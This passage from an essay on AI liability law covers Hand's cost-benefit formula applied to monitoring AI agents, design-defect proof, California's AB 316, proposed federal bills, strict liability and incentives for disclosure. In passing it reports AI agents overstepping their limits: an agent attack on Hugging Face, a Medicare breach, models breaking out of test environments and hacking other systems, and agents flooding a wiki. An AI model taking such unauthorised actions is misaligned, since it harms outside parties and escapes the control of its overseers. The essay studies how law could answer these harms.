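The excuse has its firmest legal footing in medicine, which also has the strictest testing. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a drug, so when it says that a side effect is unavoidable, someone outside the company has usually looked at the evidence. No American agency has to approve a language model before its release. Developers do most of the testing themselves and choose what to publish. Asbestos makers could also have chosen what to publish, but they did no testing. Even regulatory approval doesn't settle the matter in court. The judges in *Feldman* would not let the FDA's view of a drug replace their own weighing of its risks and benefits.

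People who take a drug or receive a transfusion stand to benefit from it, so it is easier to ask them to accept a risk, as long as someone tells them about it. Some people harmed by AI are in this position, including Lemkin and perhaps the users who confided in ChatGPT. Holmen, Scott Shambaugh and the moderator of the German wiki were more like Benavides and Angulo, who were standing at the side of the road. A warning to McGee could protect Benavides and Angulo only if McGee obeyed it, and they had no chance to read it.

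AI also changes much faster than any of the older products. Asbestos makers had more than thirty years between the first clear evidence and Borel's diagnosis, and the blood service took more than two years to introduce a test after its details became public. Within six weeks of admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken, OpenAI released an update that, by the company's own measurements, greatly improved how the model responded to suicidal users. An AI company therefore has less excuse for leaving a known fault alone for long. But the speed also supports the excuse in one respect, because developers replace their models every few months, and a fault may disappear or a new one appear before anyone has properly studied the last version. Comment k allows a maker to sell a new drug if experience so far justifies it, and doctors can gain experience with the same chemical for decades.

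The greatest difference is how easily the supplier can withdraw the product. The blood service could not have suspended transfusions while it waited for someone to invent a test. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, and xAI could switch off Grok's replies in an afternoon, with little harm to users. Withdrawing a chatbot can do more harm when people depend on it for work or company. But a developer that runs its own model can usually restrict one use and leave the rest alone, which was not possible with donated blood. It loses that ability when it publishes the model's weights, as Google did with Gemma, much as a company loses control of insulation once it is installed in people's walls.

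## What reasonable care requires when no complete fix exists

Restricting a model or adding a check costs money or makes the product less useful, so judges need a way to decide which precautions a careful company would have taken. The best-known test comes from a case about a runaway barge.

### Hand's formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

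B < P × L

A precaution is due when its burden is less than the expected loss it prevents. Judge Learned Hand decided that a barge owner should have kept somebody on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

The same calculation applies to an AI agent. Suppose a company has an agent carry out 10,000 tasks a year, and each task has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing $400,000 of harm to an outsider. On average, that is one incident every two years, or an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Suppose also that a monitor would prevent 90 per cent of these incidents and cost $30,000 a year, including staff time spent on false alarms. The monitor would avert $180,000 of expected harm a year, six times its cost, so a company that leaves it out is careless.

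In this example, alignment is still unsolved, and the agent attempts something disastrous exactly as often with a monitor as without one. It is still true that nobody can prevent the model from failing this way, but that doesn't answer the charge that the company should have bought a monitor.

| Precaution | Yearly cost to the company | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
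| Monitor | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Monitor, and a person who checks every task for $5 | $80,000 | $0 at best | $80,000 |

The company doesn't have to pay a person to check everything, because that would cost another $50,000 and avert at most $20,000 in harm. But it might have to pay a person to check some of the tasks. If 200 of them involve payments and account for half of the remaining harm, having a person approve those at $40 each would cost $8,000 and avert up to $10,000.

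An obvious objection is that real companies don't know these odds. Often they don't need to know them exactly. The monitor would be worth buying even if disasters were nearly six times rarer than the company thought. It would also be worth buying if it stopped only a fifth of them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring might not work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a good reason to test a monitor before relying on it, but a monitor has to be very poor before a company can reasonably do without one. (OpenAI's own figures suggest that the one it left off in July would have raised the alarm in time.)

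Experience can also mislead a company. Even without the monitor, it has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through the year without a disaster, and a year like that will probably lead someone to propose cutting the budget for safeguards.

The formula has limits. It requires putting a price on a human life, and American juries rarely hear it because judges usually just tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. It covers foresight, safeguards and delay, but it leaves out who bore the risk because it counts a dollar lost by a stranger the same as a dollar saved by the company.

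### The harm that remains

A company with the monitor still causes $20,000 of expected harm a year. If it has taken every precaution worth taking, it isn't negligent, and the victims of the rare disaster that gets past the monitor bear the loss themselves. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them.

Strict liability can also change whether a company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the company $40,000 a year compared with having staff do the work. After paying for the monitor, the company is $10,000 better off, while outsiders are $20,000 worse off on average. By Hand's reasoning, running this agent is careless even with the monitor, because stopping would prevent more loss than it would cost the company. If the agent saved $500,000 a year, running it would be reasonable.

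The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that courts seldom make this second comparison. They look for a precaution the defendant skipped, and rarely consider whether the defendant should have done less of the activity. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has to make the comparison itself, and will drop an agent that saves it only $40,000.

This helps clarify when releasing a model is careless in itself, a question Mark Walters's lawsuit left open. Under ordinary negligence law, a release can be careless if the remaining harm outweighs the benefits. Nobody could have shown that about ChatGPT as a whole, but it is much more plausible for a very small model that answers questions about which senators have committed rape.

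### When a whole industry is careless

Hand dealt with another common excuse fifteen years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The Weather Bureau had broadcast a forecast by radio, and other tugs had taken shelter. These two missed it because their masters' private radios were out of order and the owner, like nearly all tug owners, had not supplied any.

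Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a fair measure of care, but that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI company therefore can't clear itself by showing that its competitors also run hacking tests without a monitor. Common practice still counts as evidence, though, and a firm that does less than its competitors is in a worse position than one that does the same.

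A plaintiff who relies on *The T.J. Hooper* can fault a defendant only for omitting precautions that were "available". Radios were cheap, reliable and on sale, and some tug masters had bought their own. A program that reads an agent's working notes is available in the same way, but a model guaranteed never to misbehave is not.

### Proving that a better design existed

The owners of the lost coal could easily name the missing precaution, a radio. People who sue over an AI product have a harder job, especially in the many American states that require them to identify a reasonable alternative design. This is a practical change that would have reduced the risk without spoiling the product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopted the requirement for products in 1998.

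An engineer can show that a car's exploding fuel tank could have been safer by pointing to a rival's tank or building a better one, but an expert can't open a language model and find the faulty part. Retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and a change that removes one bad answer may introduce others. Developers also hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns on risks from AI, argues in a model bill on product liability that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to their design choices, training data and test results. Despite the group's agenda, that description is hard to dispute. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to work on OpenAI's premises.

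Plaintiffs have a better chance if they propose a change outside the model. If they argue that OpenAI should have trained a model that never gives a suicidal teenager bad advice, OpenAI can reply that nobody knows how. It can't say the same about ending or reviewing a conversation after hundreds of flags, because it already had the flags. It can also help to compare models, as Senator Blackburn did with Gemma and Gemini.

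California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This may matter a great deal to the families suing OpenAI there if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

Some lawmakers want to settle by statute whether AI systems count as products. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to them and let both officials and private people sue over defective design or a failure to warn, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then have to try to recover the money from it. A firm that builds its customer service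 on an obscure foreign model would have to choose its supplier more carefully.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would also direct courts deciding whether a model is defective to consider how people can control it, what safety and security protocols apply, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. A jury can assess those things without understanding what happens inside the model.

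### Laws aimed at the excuse

California has banned the simplest version of the excuse. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule, which began as a bill called AB 316, covers developers and users alike, so in a Californian court it would bind both OpenAI and the anonymous operator of the Matplotlib agent.

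The bill may not change many results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that there were no examples of a defendant winning with this argument. It gives Air Canada as an example of a defendant that tried the argument and lost.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would use the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) to exclude any evidence about what an AI had done. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained open. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law firm Baker Botts calls the bill's ban "narrow but targeted".

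AB 316 therefore leaves the main excuse of AI companies almost untouched. A company in California can no longer argue that the model caused the harm on its own, but it can still argue, perhaps with the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. It can also argue that it took every reasonable precaution against a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect.

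The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, went further for decisions to refuse credit. American lenders must give specific reasons when they reject an applicant. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to work those reasons out, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. In a companion circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form that wasn't the real one.

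The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several items on AI and credit denials among the withdrawals. But the bureau's reasons, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises them, were about guidance in general. It thought even lawful guidance should return only where it would reduce the compliance burden. The duty to give reasons for denying credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the bureau can't repeal. A lender that says it doesn't understand its own model faces less risk from the regulator than in 2022, but it would still have to justify its decisions in court.

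The bureau told lenders to give reasons for their decisions. It never required them to make complex models explainable, which is also an unsolved problem. A lender that can't get reasons from one model can use a simpler one or let a person decide. This demand is reasonable because lenders managed without complex models for decades. The same rule would be much harsher in a field where the opaque model does something that no simpler method can.

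### Liability for what nobody intended

The boldest proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", as quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

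AB 316 stops a defendant from escaping liability by saying that its AI acted on its own. Under the SAFE AI Act, that statement would help the plaintiff, who would have to show that the action was unintended. OpenAI's explanation of the Medicare breach, that its models "took actions we did not intend", would then come close to an admission of liability.

If developers could avoid liability by proving that they had been careful, the bill would do little more than shift the burden of proof. Otherwise, it would make them strictly liable to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Either way, Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and so far it has a single Republican backer.

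The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that existing American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Several members of Congress want to remove that doubt. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed criminal and civil liability for developers and operators whose agents hack somebody (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Blackburn's March draft would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). That standard is more workable than the shutdown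 she had demanded of Google.

Europe also has a liability gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing. The new product liability directive doesn't fill the gap for companies, because they can't claim under it.

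### SB 1047 and immature science

Companies and their allies have also cited unsolved alignment before any incident, to argue against having a legal duty at all. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters. Wiener had softened this from an earlier version that required "reasonable assurance".

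Several California members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, objected that methods for understanding and reducing these risks were still at an early stage, and that the standards that companies would need did not yet exist. A developer could not know in advance what would count as reasonable.

This argument has some merit. Nobody has good statistics on how often an AI model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, so a developer can't estimate P as it could for hallucinations. If the developer doesn't know what a court will expect, it may withhold useful models or spend money on precautions that look impressive but achieve little. A legislature that doesn't know which safeguards work should hesitate to require specific ones by law.

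But SB 1047's standard of "reasonable" care allows for ignorance. It requires what a sensible person would do with the knowledge available, and in an immature field that may be quite modest. The monitor in the example above is worth buying even if estimates of the odds vary widely. Negligence law already applied to these developers without the bill, and judges had applied it to steam boilers and early aeroplanes before there were settled standards for them.

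The argument is used before an incident to claim that the science is too immature for a duty of care, and afterwards to claim that it was too immature for anyone to have prevented the harm. Accepting both claims would leave very little responsibility. Different people have mostly made them, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 mainly because he thought it regulated models by their size and cost when it should have considered where people used them. The immaturity of the science was not his main reason.

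### Is anybody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the excuse its most serious defence. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets these conditions. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, according to rules that its maker didn't write and may not be able to read. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to deserve the blame, and that the machine can't deserve it either. He thought society had to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

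In an essay on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye takes three usual conditions for moral responsibility from Matthew Da Silva: causal control, relevant knowledge and reasonable alternatives. If no single party meets all three, there is a responsibility gap. Frye argues that in business the deployer usually does meet them, because it sets the agent's goals, guardrails and monitoring and decides who steps in when something goes wrong. People at OpenAI decided to restart the tests, even though nobody there chose the attack on Hugging Face.

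Her reply works for most of the incidents since 2016, because in those somebody had skipped a safeguard. It doesn't fully answer Matthias. Suppose the company in the example buys the monitor, has a person approve the payments, and uses the agent only for work that is worth the risk. One year the monitor misses something and a stranger loses $400,000. The company did choose to deploy the agent, but that was a good decision, and it would be unfair to call the company careless because it was unlucky, so there is a real gap in blame.

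The stranger who lost $400,000 through somebody else's profitable decision can still be compensated. A law can make the company pay without proof that it was at fault, and the English court applied such a law to infected blood.

### The case for strict liability

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants to do this for the most advanced AI. Slabe explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that Weil puts developing such AI in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals.

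Unsolved alignment supports his argument. American courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Roughly, they consider whether the activity carries a serious risk of harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. A developer that insists nobody can make its agents safe has done much to prove the first part. The second is harder to prove because more than a billion people now use AI, though very few organisations train the most powerful models.

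The difficulty of proving a better design is another good argument for strict liability. In the worked example, a company would buy the monitor under either rule, because a plaintiff could easily point to its absence. But a developer might also reduce the danger by cleaning up its training data or testing for another month, and no outsider would know that it could have done so. The developer could save money under negligence by skipping these precautions, but under strict liability it would still have to pay for the resulting harm.

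A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect, or that humans had lost control of the model. In its summary of the bill, the institute says that the industry faces "almost none" of the accountability demanded of far less dangerous activities. That is an exaggeration, and the institute explains on the same page that the bill would add to existing claims for negligence and defective products. The bill would also void contracts that make customers pay on a developer's behalf.

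Strict liability can discourage worthwhile innovation, which is the usual objection to it. In the simplest case, it discourages only uses of AI that cost more than they're worth, like the agent that saves $40,000 and causes $50,000 in total costs. But the benefits of AI often go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose an agent with the same $50,000 in costs does work worth $60,000 to society, but the company can charge only $45,000 for it. Under negligence, the company runs the agent, and society is $10,000 better off. Under strict liability, the company would lose $5,000, so it stops. A matching subsidy could solve this in theory, but legislators don't reliably pass one.

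A company whose liability averages $20,000 a year would rather pay a steady insurance premium than $400,000 once in a while. Insurers can offer this if they know the odds and the disasters don't all come at once. AI may not meet either condition. Models change every few months, so old claims are a poor guide to new ones. Thousands of firms may also use the same model, and if one faulty update cost a thousand of them $400,000 each, the total would be $400 million in a week. In the worst disasters, damages could exceed everything the developer owns, which is the most it can lose.

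Weil has proposed compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable disaster, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. The proposal is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate how close the world had come to a catastrophe that didn't happen, and SB 1047's critics said nobody had those numbers. Even supporters of liability evidently haven't settled who pays, as *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports.

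Private lawsuits also depend on someone choosing to sue. Slabe points out that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it, which was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Strict liability would have given Hugging Face a stronger claim, but it might still have preferred not to sue.

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would therefore add a criminal offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI, even if only for internal use, and that the AI had caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He takes this structure from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation commits an offence if it fails to prevent certain frauds and can't show that it had reasonable procedures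 to prevent them. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting careful companies would weaken the stigma of a conviction and deter useful work.

This is probably the neatest way to test the excuse. The company could argue that alignment is unsolved, but it would have to produce records of what it did about the problem. Slabe would also have the court examine the company's own conduct rather than whether an AI can have a guilty mind. His version has a gap, though, since a firm that deploys somebody else's model has not developed it.

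### Does liability punish candour?

All these proposals give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its engineers quiet. A company that has watched lawyers and critics use OpenAI's admissions against OpenAI may publish less. It may even test less, to avoid creating documents that prove it knew about a problem.

Not testing is risky, as the asbestos companies found. But a company has a legal reason to say nothing if it discovers an odd new behaviour that no outsider would expect it to have found.

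Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safeguard that a company added after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making fixes. The plaintiff can still use the safeguard for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company disputes that. A company that tells the jury "nobody could have prevented this" may therefore lose the protection, and the plaintiff could then present evidence of a monitor the company installed the following month.

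The protection is weaker in California, whose Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. Neither rule treats an ordinary admission, such as OpenAI's blog post, as a protected repair.

Aviation offers a broader model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports against them, though it can still prove a violation from other evidence. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

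An AI version could follow the same principle. A developer would report an incident promptly to a public agency. Plaintiffs could not use the report itself, but they could still demand the underlying logs and emails. The developer would separately have to tell anyone who was harmed. A developer that hid an incident would get no protection.

Some bills are much more favorable to developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers conditional protection from liability and require them to disclose how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Such harms include at least 100 deaths or serious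 injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The Illinois bill would reward disclosure too generously, because it would protect a developer's conduct as well as its disclosures. A developer that published its documents and then carelessly left out a $30,000 monitor would owe nothing for a disaster that killed a hundred people, since it would be liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

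Making reports compulsory would reduce the problem, because companies could no longer choose whether to disclose an incident based on the legal costs. But the rules have to cover the right events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

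Medicine provides some evidence that being open about errors need not be financially ruinous. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and that the hospitals resolved claims faster. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the policy may not explain the whole decline.

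An AI developer can't count on the same result. A patient usually knows which hospital treated her and can sue it even if it says nothing. The moderator of the German wiki didn't know whose agents were filling his site, and if OpenAI had never confirmed that they were its agents, he might have had nobody to sue.
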